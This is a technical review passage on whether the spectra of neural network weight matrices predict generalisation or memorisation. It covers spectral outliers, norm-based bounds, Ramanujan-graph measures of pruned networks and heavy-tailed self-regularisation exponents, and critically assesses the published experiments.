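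Outliers have two advantages over the spectral gap. First, the threshold is proportional to s, so halving every weight halves both the outlier and the edge, and the outlier stays above the edge. Second, outliers can still be detected when several directions are equally strong. If a layer has learned the sine and cosine of one wave, each with strength 1, it has two singular values near 1.48. The gap between them is close to zero, but both are well above the edge at 1.31.

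However, an outlier can arise without learning. In the untrained layer's matrix of absolute weights |W|, the positive mean of the entries acts like a direction of strength 5.5. This produces an outlier because it is far above the threshold of 0.34 for the variation around that mean.

The model of noise plus a few directions fits some real layers better than others. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found a random bulk with a few outliers in small or old networks, such as LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum had a long tail (discussed in a later section) and no clear edge between signal and noise. The theorem also assumes that the learned directions are few and unrelated to the noise. In a trained network, they are only approximately unrelated to it, because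 the random starting weights influence what the network learns.

### Rotating and rescaling the weights

Singular values describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs, but not which inputs it stretches or where it sends them. Rotating a layer's singular vectors while keeping its spectrum the same changes the function it computes.

Reordering is a simple kind of rotation. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the first matrix holds one list of weights for each of the 113 numbers. Randomly shuffling these lists among the numbers doesn't change the singular values of any matrix, of |W|, or of any pruning mask. But when given 5, the network may now use the weights it learned for 17, and its accuracy falls to about 1 in 113.

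The second argument shows that the spectrum cannot in general separate networks, even when we know that they fit their training pairs. The shuffled network does not cover this case because it also fails on its training pairs, while both copies of the network in our original question fit theirs.

ReLU neurons replace negative numbers with zero. If we multiply all the incoming weights of such a neuron by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's output stays the same for every input. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling whole layers this way can make the training loss look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. The paper used this result to criticise a different family of measures, which predict generalisation from how flat the loss is around the final weights.

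Unlike rescaling a whole layer, rescaling individual neurons also changes the stable rank and the ratio σ1/σ2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ratio σ1/σ2 rises from 1 to 10 and the stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01. If we divide the first neuron's outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function.

With this trick we could take a ReLU network that has memorised its data and give one of its layers the same weighted spectral gap as the matching layer of a network that generalises. The memorising network would still give the same wrong answers on unseen examples, so no cut-off on the gap can separate all memorising networks from all generalising ones. The same trick can lower a layer's stable rank to anywhere between its current value and 1. Neither the gap nor the stable rank determines generalisation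 by itself, so any link between them and generalisation must come from how training chooses among the possible weights.

There is reason to expect such a link because training treats rescaled copies of a network differently. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains that scaling a weight down scales its gradient up, so in a badly balanced network, gradient descent can make the small weights grow very large while barely changing the large ones. Weight decay also moves the network towards copies with a smaller sum of squared weights. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron both have length 1. Multiplying one set by 10 and dividing the other by 10 raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01 without improving the function, and weight decay would gradually undo the change. Networks trained in the same way may therefore have comparable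 spectra, but a link found under one training recipe may not hold under another.

### One outlier, several outcomes

Even when training produces an outlier, its effect depends on its direction. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The paper's model has more inputs than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and it uses the set with the smallest norm.

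The outlier in their theorem comes from the data. Each input consists of noise, with variance 1 in every direction, plus extra variance γ along one direction u. The correct weights β have length 1, and c is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. For large problems with c above 1 and no errors in the labels, the expected squared error on new examples is

$$\left(1-\frac1c\right)\left[1+(\beta\cdot u)^2\,\frac{\gamma c^2-2\gamma c-\gamma^2}{(\gamma+c)^2}\right].$$

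The strength of the outlier enters through γ, and its alignment with the target enters through β·u. With ten inputs per training example, the formula gives these errors:

| Extra variance γ | Error if β is at right angles to u | Error if β points along u | Variance of the target if β points along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.48 | 11 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1,001 |

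The error for an aligned target first rises with γ and then falls. This happens because the model recovers only a share (γ + 1)/(γ + c) of the weight along u, which is 55% at γ = 10. A stronger outlier increases this share, but it also makes new inputs vary more along u, so the missing weight causes more error. The increase in the share outweighs this effect only when γ is large. For c above 2, alignment reduces the error only if γ is greater than c(c − 2), which is 80 here.

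Li and Sonthalia then let c grow without limit, and call overfitting benign if the error goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive value and catastrophic if it grows without limit. If γ stays fixed, overfitting is tempered for every target. If γ grows more slowly than c², overfitting is catastrophic for any target that depends at all on u and tempered for a target perpendicular to u. If γ grows faster than c², overfitting is benign for a target exactly along u and tempered for all others. The same outlier can therefore occur with two different outcomes, depending on the target.

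"Catastrophic" refers to the absolute error, so it sounds worse than it is. At γ = 40, the aligned target has the larger error, 1.48, but this is less than 4% of the target's variance. For the target at right angles, the error of 0.90 is 90% of the variance, so the model has learned very little. Measured by the share of variance explained, alignment helps in every row of the table. By either measure, the outlier alone does not determine the error.

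An outlier can be visible while alignment still increases the absolute error. Li and Sonthalia say that the outlier separates from the bulk when γ exceeds (1 + √c)², about 17 for c = 10, where the signal alone would be as strong as the edge of the noise. By the threshold derived above, the outlier separates much earlier, at γ = √c, or about 3.2. With either threshold, the outlier is visible and alignment increases the absolute error over a wide range of strengths, up to 80.

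They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on data of this kind and varied how strongly the target depended on the outlier's part of the input. Alignment with the outlier increased the error when this dependence was 0.1, reduced it at 1 and increased it again at 10. This suggests that the effect is not limited to linear models, but the outlier was again in the data. Prakash and Martin extend the idea to outliers in weight matrices, including the correlation traps covered later. Some of the outliers they found had no effect on the network's behaviour, some supported useful predictions and some went with overfitting, so they test each one's effect separately.

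### What norm-based bounds prove

One kind of theorem, the generalisation bound, connects singular values directly to test error. It guarantees that, with high probability, a network's test error is no higher than some number computed from its weights and training data. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves the best-known spectral bound.

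Their bound uses the network's margins. The margin on an example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer, so a large margin means a confident correct answer. For N training examples and any margin μ above zero, the bound has the form

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training margins at or below }\mu\;+\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert\,R}{\mu N}\right)+\text{a small term},$$

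where ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the training inputs, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. For a ReLU network, the spectral complexity R is

$$R=\left(\prod_i\sigma_1(W_i)\right)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_1(W_i)}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here r_i is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all neurons in layer i. The product of leading singular values appears because it limits how far apart the network can move the outputs of two nearby inputs. A network that can separate similar inputs only slightly is less able to memorise arbitrary labels with a large margin.

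The gap between σ1 and σ2 has no special role in the bound. A related version in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) multiplies the product of the squared leading singular values by the sum of the layers' stable ranks. For a fixed σ1, the guarantee is better when a layer uses fewer directions. This fits the Fourier solution, which needs only about ten. Although a low value of the bound limits the test error, a high value does not show that the network has memorised anything.

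Calculating the bound also requires the training data, because the margins are calculated from it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that margins mean little unless divided by a measure of the weights, since scaling up the weights can inflate every margin without changing any answer. Dividing by R solves this problem and removes the effect of rescaling whole layers against each other, but not the effect of rescaling single neurons. In the 2 × 2 example above, if the second layer also starts as the identity matrix, the product of leading singular values rises from 1 to 10 while the function stays the same.

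The measure is a fairly good rough guide to how difficult a training task is. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of leading singular values closely followed the difference between test and training error, whereas the ordinary weight norm did not. The product kept growing after that difference levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. The margins divided by R were clearly smaller for random labels. They were about as small for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, even though a network can learn a real rule from its labels. The measure therefore seems to track difficulty, which is not quite the same as memorisation.

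These bounds are extremely loose as guarantees. In a network with three layers of 500 × 500 weights that still look like their random starting values, with s = 1/√500, each σ1 is about 2 and each r_i is about 500. With 50,000 training inputs of length 1, the main term of the bound is about 46/μ, before including the hidden constants and logarithms. The network can stretch an input by a factor of at most 8, which limits the margin to about 11. The bound on the error rate is therefore at least 4, which researchers call vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1.

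Later work has not changed this much for spectral measures. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) says that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and that some are negatively correlated with generalisation, so that networks with better guarantees did worse. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) makes the same two points. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, got bounds below 1 for two-layer networks with up to 262,144 hidden neurons, on two-class image tasks such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. However, their main quantity, which is not spectral, multiplies the size of each hidden neuron's outgoing weight by the distance its incoming weights have moved since the start of training, and adds up the results.

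Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, used all the singular values of each matrix. Their bound can treat a matrix in terms of its rank (the number of non-zero singular values), its weight norm or anything in between, whichever is most favourable after training. When they applied an adapted version to small BERT language models, the rank was the most favourable option for every matrix, so the sizes of the singular values below the largest made no difference to the result. They expect the actual bounds to be vacuous at this scale and note that their analysis ignores how training arrived at the weights. Similarly, Bartlett and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown that ordinary training leads to networks with large margins.

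## Comparisons of pruned image classifiers

Theory leaves open whether training tends to produce a recognisable spectrum in networks that generalise, so the question needs experiments. Early experiments with Ramanujan measures compared pruned image classifiers. Their results are hard to interpret because of density, the share of weights a network keeps. A network that keeps more weights usually has both a larger Ramanujan gap and higher accuracy, whether or not the two are otherwise connected.

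### Winning tickets and the bound

Pal and colleagues asked what winning lottery tickets have in common apart from their low density. They pruned two small networks in steps and checked whether each layer's mask met the Ramanujan bound. LeNet, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, had layers of 784 × 300, 300 × 100 and 100 × 10. Conv4, trained on CIFAR-10, had four convolutional and three fully connected layers. In LeNet, all the layers met the bound at first, then only some did, and finally none. They report that accuracy and robustness to noise started to fall as many of the layers stopped meeting the bound.

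They also turned the property into a rule for pruning each layer only as far as the bound allows. On all their data sets, this rule clearly improved iterative magnitude pruning, the procedure Frankle and Carbin used to find winning tickets.

However, as the 500 × 48 example showed, a random mask's Ramanujan gap also shrinks as density falls. If a mask keeps each weight of an n × m layer with probability p, its σ2 is close to √(p(1−p)) (√n + √m), by the random-matrix formula used earlier. This equals the Ramanujan bound at a density of about

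$$p\approx\frac{1}{(nm)^{1/4}}.$$

For LeNet, that is about 18% in the output layer, 8% in the middle layer and 4.5% in the first layer. For Conv4, it ranges from about 16% in the first convolutional layer to under 3% in the largest fully connected layer. Accuracy also tends to fall when a network keeps so few weights, so the two declines could coincide even if the arrangement of the connections made no difference.

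The pruning rule may help for another reason. According to the formula, a layer needs a minimum density to meet the bound, and this minimum is higher for small layers. The rule therefore protects small layers from losing nearly all their weights, which might improve accuracy by itself.

### Masks of equal density

Hoang and colleagues removed the effect of density by comparing masks that keep the same number of weights. They studied five methods of pruning at initialisation, which chooses the mask before training starts:

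- Uniform random pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer.
- ERK also removes weights at random but lets small layers keep a larger share.
- SNIP keeps the weights for which the product of weight and gradient is largest.
- GraSP removes weights that hinder the flow of gradients.
- SynFlow replaces all weights with their absolute values, passes an input of ones through the network and removes the weights that contribute least, over many rounds.

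The comparison used ResNet-34 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs with three random seeds, and also included results for CIFAR-100. GraSP failed to produce a usable mask for VGG-16. Both accuracy and the Ramanujan gap rose with density, but at any given density the gap did not predict which pruning method would give the most accurate network.

Hoang and colleagues blame the bound's use of average degrees, which penalises uneven masks. At high sparsity, only masks with an exceptionally small σ2 meet the bound, and their edges are spread as evenly as a random graph's. Searching for the largest Ramanujan gap can therefore select an effectively random mask and reject masks that are well connected but uneven.

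Their replacement is the second score mentioned earlier, the iterative mean difference of bound. The steps are:

1. Find subgraphs of the mask in which every input neuron has the same number of connections, dᵢ, where dᵢ is at least 3.
2. For each subgraph Kᵢ, compute σ2 and the average degree dR of the output neurons.
3. Subtract σ2 from the bound for that subgraph.
4. Average the differences over all the subgraphs.

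With |K| as the number of subgraphs, this gives

$$\Delta_{\text{imdb}}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{d_i-1}+\sqrt{d_R-1}-\sigma_2(K_i)\right).$$

For example, inputs with three connections could form one subgraph and inputs with four could form another. An input with unusually many connections then affects only its own subgraph. This only partly corrects the problem, because the output side still uses an average, and an output neuron with many connections can raise σ2 in several subgraphs.

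In their plots, pruning methods with a higher value of this measure gave more accurate networks at high sparsity, but the link weakened as density rose. This is modest evidence, because four methods would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and results at neighbouring densities are not independent.

### A coefficient for randomness

Hoang and colleagues also wanted to detect when a well-connected mask is no different from a random one. Take a set S of input neurons and the set N(S) of all output neurons connected to them. Let D be the difference, ignoring its sign, between the number of edges joining the two sets and the number expected by chance. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, their normalised random coefficient is

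$$c=\frac{1}{nm}\left[\left(\frac{\sigma_2^2}{4}+1\right)\sqrt{|S||N(S)|}-D\right],$$

and they call the mask a random expander if c is zero or negative.

The derivation is not sound. It assumes that D/√(|S||N(S)|) is at least as large as the average degree. But when S contains every input, D is zero for any mask that leaves every output with a connection. The formula also gives a lower, more "random" value when the number of edges is further from chance, although one would expect the opposite. The best support for the coefficient is that, in a practical check, masks from the two random methods always had values of zero or below.

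The coefficient behaved in opposite ways in the two architectures. Masks with better expansion gave higher accuracy in both, but they were less random in VGG-16 and more random in ResNet-34. Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet's skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let signals bypass a badly pruned layer. When they removed these connections from ResNet-34, the masks became less random as density fell, and the coefficient began to correlate with accuracy. Adding skip connections to VGG-16 would be a useful test in the other direction.

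Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Frankle and others that casts doubt on all such measures. Frankle's group randomly shuffled masks produced by pruning at initialisation within each layer, and the networks still performed surprisingly well. Shuffling preserves each layer's density but gives it the Ramanujan gap of a random mask. If the networks remain accurate after shuffling, the useful information in these masks is mostly the number of weights kept in each layer, and a measure of how those weights are arranged can predict accuracy mainly by tracking those numbers.

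### Masks sampled during training

In *Don't Just Prune by Magnitude!*, Hoang and colleagues studied masks that change during dynamic sparse training, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights and adds new connections at random, keeping the sparsity fixed. They used this method on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with 99% of the weights removed. They saved the mask and weights every 1,500 steps over 250 epochs, then trained each saved network fully to measure its accuracy.

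On CIFAR-100, accuracy had a correlation of −0.85 with the Ramanujan gap and +0.95 with the weighted spectral gap, in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The introduction nevertheless describes the correlation between performance and the weighted gap as negative. The contradiction seems to come from a confusion between two forms of the measure. Besides the gap of the whole layer, Hoang and colleagues define an iterative form, which averages σ1 − σ2 of the absolute weights over regular subgraphs. Their results differ in sign between the two forms:

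| Measure | Whole layer | Average over regular subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan gap | falls as accuracy rises (−0.85) | rises with accuracy |
| Weighted spectral gap | rises with accuracy (+0.95) | falls as accuracy rises |

The introduction uses the symbol for the whole-layer form, but its claim fits only the iterative form. The two can disagree because strongly connected neurons dominate the whole-layer gap, while the iterative form is an average that gives every subgraph equal weight, however few connections it has. The whole-layer result also reverses the trend Minegishi and colleagues report for modular addition, where the weighted gap narrows as the network generalises.

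Training time could explain all four trends. Hoang and colleagues found that masks saved later in the run gave more accurate networks. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) reports that dynamic sparse training converges to a characteristic distribution of incoming connections per neuron, whatever the starting mask. If some neurons gather many connections during training, σ2 of the mask rises and the Ramanujan gap falls. The method also keeps removing the smallest weights, so the remaining weights may grow larger and widen the weighted gap. Both gaps could then correlate strongly with accuracy without affecting it, since any two quantities that change steadily over the same run are strongly correlated.

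Comparing masks saved at the same step in many separate runs would remove this problem. The reported correlations instead combine masks from all stages of training.

The same doubt applies to the paper's strongest correlations. Hoang and colleagues treat the four measures of every layer as coordinates and calculate how far a network has moved from its starting point. This distance correlated with accuracy at 0.99 for ResNet-18 and 0.97 for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and at between 0.71 and 0.96 for the three networks on CIFAR-10. But if the measures drift steadily in one direction, this distance also grows with time.

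Their pruning experiment avoids the problem because it selects masks before training. For each pruning method, they generated 1,000 candidate masks and searched for the ones that maximised this distance. On CIFAR-10, these are the accuracies of the original masks and the average accuracies of the selected ones:

| Method | ResNet-18, original | ResNet-18, selected | ResNet-34, original | ResNet-34, selected |
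|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.43% | 85.72% | 88.23% | 88.56% |
| ERK | 88.92% | 91.05% | 91.18% | 91.98% |
| SNIP | 89.54% | 89.80% | 91.30% | 91.58% |
| GraSP | 91.39% | 91.68% | 91.27% | 91.48% |

The large gain for ERK on ResNet-18, which the paper highlights, is probably an error, because the average of 91.05% is higher than the 90.42% given for the best single mask. The other gains are between 0.2 and 0.8 points, with a standard deviation between masks of 0.1 to 0.2. Selection therefore seems to help slightly, but the distance combines four measures, so the result does not show that the weighted spectral gap is responsible.

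### Density as a rival predictor

Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations*, tested directly whether Ramanujan measures give any information beyond density. They trained 1,260 pruned networks, with three runs for each combination of seven pruning methods, four architectures, three image data sets and five sparsity levels from 60% to 98%. The Ramanujan gap and both iterative measures varied from layer to layer in nearly the same pattern as density.

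They then used each measure to rank the pruning methods by expected accuracy. The scores below show how well each ranking matched the true one, with extra weight on the top places. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of seven methods would score about 0.3.

| Network | Average layer density | Ramanujan gap | Iterative mean difference of bound | Iterative weighted gap | Mixture of 16 graph measures |
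|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-6 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Cunegatti and colleagues conclude that the Ramanujan measures are seldom more informative than density. For the three residual networks, neither density nor the Ramanujan gap does much better than chance. The iterative weighted gap does somewhat better on ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, but not reliably. On ResNet-32 it scored 0.77 at 80% sparsity but 0.14 at 90%.

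The mixture in the last column comes from a different kind of graph. The usual graph of a convolutional layer ignores the size of the image, and the graphs of neighbouring layers do not fit together. Cunegatti and colleagues instead gave every position in every layer's input and output its own node and joined the layers into one multipartite graph, whose nodes form several groups with no edges inside a group. They computed 16 measures on this graph, including the number of neurons that receive signals but have no path onwards, the number of neighbours within two steps and the spectral gap of the whole network.

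Regression models used these measures to predict how much accuracy each network lost through pruning. At a fixed sparsity, they explained 50–59% of the variation, compared with 2–28% for measures from the usual layer graphs. Part of this advantage may come from comparing networks across different architectures and data sets, since whole-graph measures can also indicate a network's architecture. The ranking mixture has a further advantage because its weights come from accuracy results for the same pool of networks.

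The spectral gap of the whole network correlated only weakly with accuracy loss when sparsity was fixed. When Cunegatti and colleagues fixed the architecture and let sparsity vary, networks with a larger gap generally lost clearly less accuracy. One would expect this pattern if the gap mainly measures how many weights remain.

### Networks built from Ramanujan graphs

In *Sparse Neural Architectures via Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs*, Kalra, Biswas and colleagues (2024) instead used explicit constructions to build masks that are certain to meet the bound, then tested how well they train. For square fully connected layers, they used graphs from number theory. For example, they replaced a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with a graph of 2,448 neurons on each side and 30 connections per neuron, which keeps 0.43% of the weights. With only this layer pruned, VGG-13's accuracy fell from 92% to 91% on CIFAR-10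 and from 66% to 63% on CIFAR-100.

For convolutional layers, they used the construction of Burnwal and colleagues, described earlier. They then compared whole networks at a density of about 5% with networks pruned by other methods:

| Data set and network | Ramanujan | Uniform random | ERK | SynFlow or GraSP | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91% | 89% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
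| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66% | 60% | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 56% | 50% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 40% | 35% | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 48% | 45% | 47% | 29% | 56% |

The fourth column of accuracies is for SynFlow on VGG-16 and GraSP on ResNet-34. The Ramanujan networks are 2 to 6 points more accurate than those from uniform random pruning in every row. Compared with ERK, which is also random, they are equally accurate in three rows, 1 point more accurate in two and 4 points more accurate in one.

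The tie with ERK probably reflects how each method divides the weights among layers. The dimensions that Kalra and colleagues list for ResNet-34 imply that the construction keeps about 11% of the weights in convolutional layers with 64 input and 64 output channels, but under 4% in those with 512 of each. Small layers therefore keep a larger share, as they do under ERK. Uniform random pruning differs from the Ramanujan networks both in how it arranges weights within layers and in how it divides them among layers, so ERK is the fairer comparison, and it shows little difference that the Ramanujan property could explain. The main exception is the 4-point lead on CIFAR-100.

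Kalra and colleagues argue that their method, unlike random masks, guarantees a path from every input neuron to the output, but random masks rarely lack such paths at these densities. *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity* (2026) finds that in fully connected networks with ERK-style random masks, connectivity from input to output stays nearly perfect until about 99.6% of the weights are removed. The Ramanujan construction also leaves some neurons out, because its dimensions depend on prime numbers. In a convolutional layer with 512 output channels, it connects only 361 of them.

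Kalra's group later applied the expander analysis to recurrent networks, which process sequences, in *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance* (2024). *EGGS-PTP* (2025) uses expander graphs to guide the pruning of large language models. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) describes a method by Esguerra and others that combines Ramanujan masks with orthogonal starting weights, so any gain could come from either the mask or the weights.

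Some recent theory instead uses the spectrum of a kernel that measures how training on one example changes the network's output on another. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that as networks become wider, the masks from each pruning method approach a characteristic limit called a graphon, a function that gives the density of connections at each position in a layer. The paper derives the kernel from this limit and links the kernel's spectrum to how well the sparse network trains. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) adds a generalisation bound. Unlike the Ramanujan gap, this kernel depends on the input data as well as the mask.

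### Accuracy and memorisation

The image studies measured the accuracy of sparse networks after training, not memorisation. If a network with only 1% of its weights left does badly on new images, it may have memorised its training images or it may be too small to fit them, and test accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, tested memorisation more directly. They trained small networks on tabular data in which 40% of the labels were wrong, and tracked the difference between training and validation accuracy. This difference grew in ordinary dense networks as they memorised the wrong labels. It was smaller in networks that combined a skip connection with a sparse layer wired as an expander graph. With 40% label noise, such sparse layers improved accuracy on 93% of 30 data sets, but they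 gave no reliable advantage with clean labels.

Schonfeld and Wisnia also varied the wiring to test whether the expander graph was responsible for the reduced memorisation. They concluded that the cause was the combination of skip connection and sparse layer, not the graph's structure.

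## Heavy-tailed self-regularisation and surveys of trained models

The spectral measures in the pruning studies use only the one or two largest singular values of a layer. Since 2018 Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have argued that the shape of the whole spectrum is more informative. According to their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training gradually replaces the random bulk of a layer's eigenvalues with a long tail. They use the tail exponent α to measure how well the layer has learned. Martin and his co-authors have tested this on hundreds of public models, including language models. Most of those models were already known to generalise, so the surveys are better evidence about undertrained networks than about networks that have memorised their data.

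### From a random bulk to a heavy tail

The theory uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which in an untrained layer form the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Martin and Mahoney describe five phases that a layer can pass through from there, plus a sixth in which training has gone wrong, and call them the "5+1" phases:

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur bulk | MiniAlexNet, batch size 250 or more |
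| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues just past the edge | MiniAlexNet, batch size 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers beyond an intact bulk | MiniAlexNet, batch size 32; LeNet5 |
| Bulk-decay | No sharp edge, and the bulk runs into a tail | MiniAlexNet, smaller batches |
| Heavy-tailed | A power law fits better than any random bulk | MiniAlexNet, batch size 2; AlexNet |
| Rank collapse (the "+1") | Many eigenvalues are zero | MiniAlexNet, extreme penalty on the weight norm |

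The eigenvalues of LeNet5 and AlexNet show the difference between outliers and long tails. In the first fully connected layer of LeNet5, the bulk ends at about 3.5 and a few separate outliers lie between 5 and 25. In the matching layer of AlexNet, the histogram falls smoothly out to eigenvalues of about 30.

A power-law tail has a density proportional to λ^(−α), which appears as a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 if α is 2 and by 16 if α is 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

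Power-law spectra are familiar from random matrices with occasional huge entries. Suppose the entries are independent, with a density that falls as 1/|x|^(1+μ). If μ is small, the biggest entries dominate the matrix, and each of the largest eigenvalues is close to the square of one big entry. Substituting λ = x² into the density of the entries gives a density for λ proportional to

$$\lambda^{-(1+\mu/2)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{\mu}{2}.$$

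Trained layers have the same kind of spectrum, but their entries are not unusually large. The tail must come from how the entries are arranged, because it disappears when we shuffle them at random. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows this for a layer of the image classifier VGG16, whose spectrum returns to the Marchenko–Pastur shape after shuffling. No exact theory exists for matrices with strongly correlated entries, so Martin and Mahoney use matrices with huge entries only as a stand-in.

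For the MiniAlexNet results in the table, Martin and Mahoney changed only the batch size, the number of training examples used for each update. Smaller batches gave heavier tails and better test accuracy. They conclude that small batches let the network extract finer correlations from its data.

Undertraining is a simpler explanation for part of this. All the runs had the same learning rate and a limit of 100 passes through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a network with a batch size of 500 made at most 10,000 updates, while one with a batch size of 2 could make 2.5 million. Above a batch size of about 100, training accuracy fell as well, so the large-batch networks had not finished learning their data, let alone memorised it.

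*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) repeats the experiment with a stopping rule based on training loss, which reduces this problem, although a run could also end after 200 passes. The spectrum again changed from random-like to heavy-tailed as the batch size fell, and at a batch size of 5 the matrix lost much of its rank. But the learning rate was 2 divided by the batch size, so it rose from 0.002 to 0.4 as the batch size fell from 1,000 to 5, and either change could have produced the heavy tails.

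### Fitting the tail exponent

Martin and Mahoney estimate α with a standard method by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. It assumes that, above some starting value λ₀, the eigenvalues have the density

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{\alpha-1}{\lambda_0}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_0}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

For n eigenvalues above λ₀, the logarithm of their joint probability is

$$n\ln(\alpha-1)-n\ln\lambda_0-\alpha\sum_i\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_0}.$$

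The maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\hat\alpha = 1+\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_0)}.$$

The random error of this estimate is about (α − 1)/√n. With α = 3 and 25 eigenvalues in the tail, that is 0.4.

The formula works for any λ₀, so the method needs a rule for where the tail starts. It tries many values of λ₀ and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D for each. D is the largest difference, over all λ, between the share of tail eigenvalues below λ and the share the fitted power law predicts. The method keeps the λ₀ with the smallest D. WeightWatcher, Martin's open-source tool, automates these steps.

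The choice of λ₀ can change α a great deal. The untrained 500 × 48 layer from earlier sections is a useful test, because its spectrum is a pure Marchenko–Pastur bulk with no power-law tail. Applying the formulas to a smooth version of that bulk gives:

| Start of the tail λ₀ | Eigenvalues in the tail | Fitted α | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (the smallest eigenvalue) | 48 | 2.4 | 0.22 |
| 1.10 | 18 | 6.2 | 0.13 |
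| 1.41 | 6 | 13 | 0.12 |

The same noise can appear almost perfectly trained or not trained at all. The distance rule correctly rejects the first start but hardly distinguishes between the other two, so small random differences in the draw would determine whether the software reports 6 or 13.

The fit can be ambiguous for trained layers too. Martin and Hinrichs plot D against λ₀ for a layer of VGG19 and find two almost equally good minima, one of which they consider a bad fit. They say this is not uncommon. Martin and Mahoney trust the method only for exponents from about 1.5 to 3.5, and Martin and Hinrichs say that an exponent above 6 is uninformative for matrices of the size they studied, because so little of the tail is left to measure.

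Most large models fall in or near the reliable range. Martin and Mahoney fitted 24 layers of image classifiers and 82 layers of language-processing models, and more than 80% had α between 2 and 4. A smaller α does not always mean a better model when the architectures differ. The final layer of AlexNet had an α of 3.02, while that of ResNet-152, a much more accurate network, had 3.52.

### The claimed ranges and the case for α = 2

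Martin and Hinrichs consider a layer undertrained if its α is above 6, good if it is between 2 and 6, and overfitted if it is below 2. Within the good range, they consider smaller values better and 2 ideal.

Other papers set different upper limits for α. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses a hard lower limit of 2 and a loose upper limit of 5 to 6, depending on the shape of the matrix. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the good range as 2 to 4 and calls layers above 4 undertrained. A layer with α = 5 would therefore be in the good range under the first paper's limits but undertrained under the second's.

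The limit of 6 partly reflects the size of real matrices. The theory places good layers in the same class as random matrices with μ between 2 and 4, for which the formula α = 1 + μ/2 gives an α between 2 and 3. In matrices of realistic size, the fitted exponent is higher than the formula predicts, by an amount that depends on the matrix's shape, and values for this class extend up to about 6.

The lower limit of 2 has a clearer meaning. In a sample of n values from a power law, the largest value grows roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). If α is above 2, the largest value grows more slowly than the total, so no single direction holds much of the squared weight norm in a large layer. If α is below 2, the largest eigenvalue holds a sizeable share of the norm however large the layer is.

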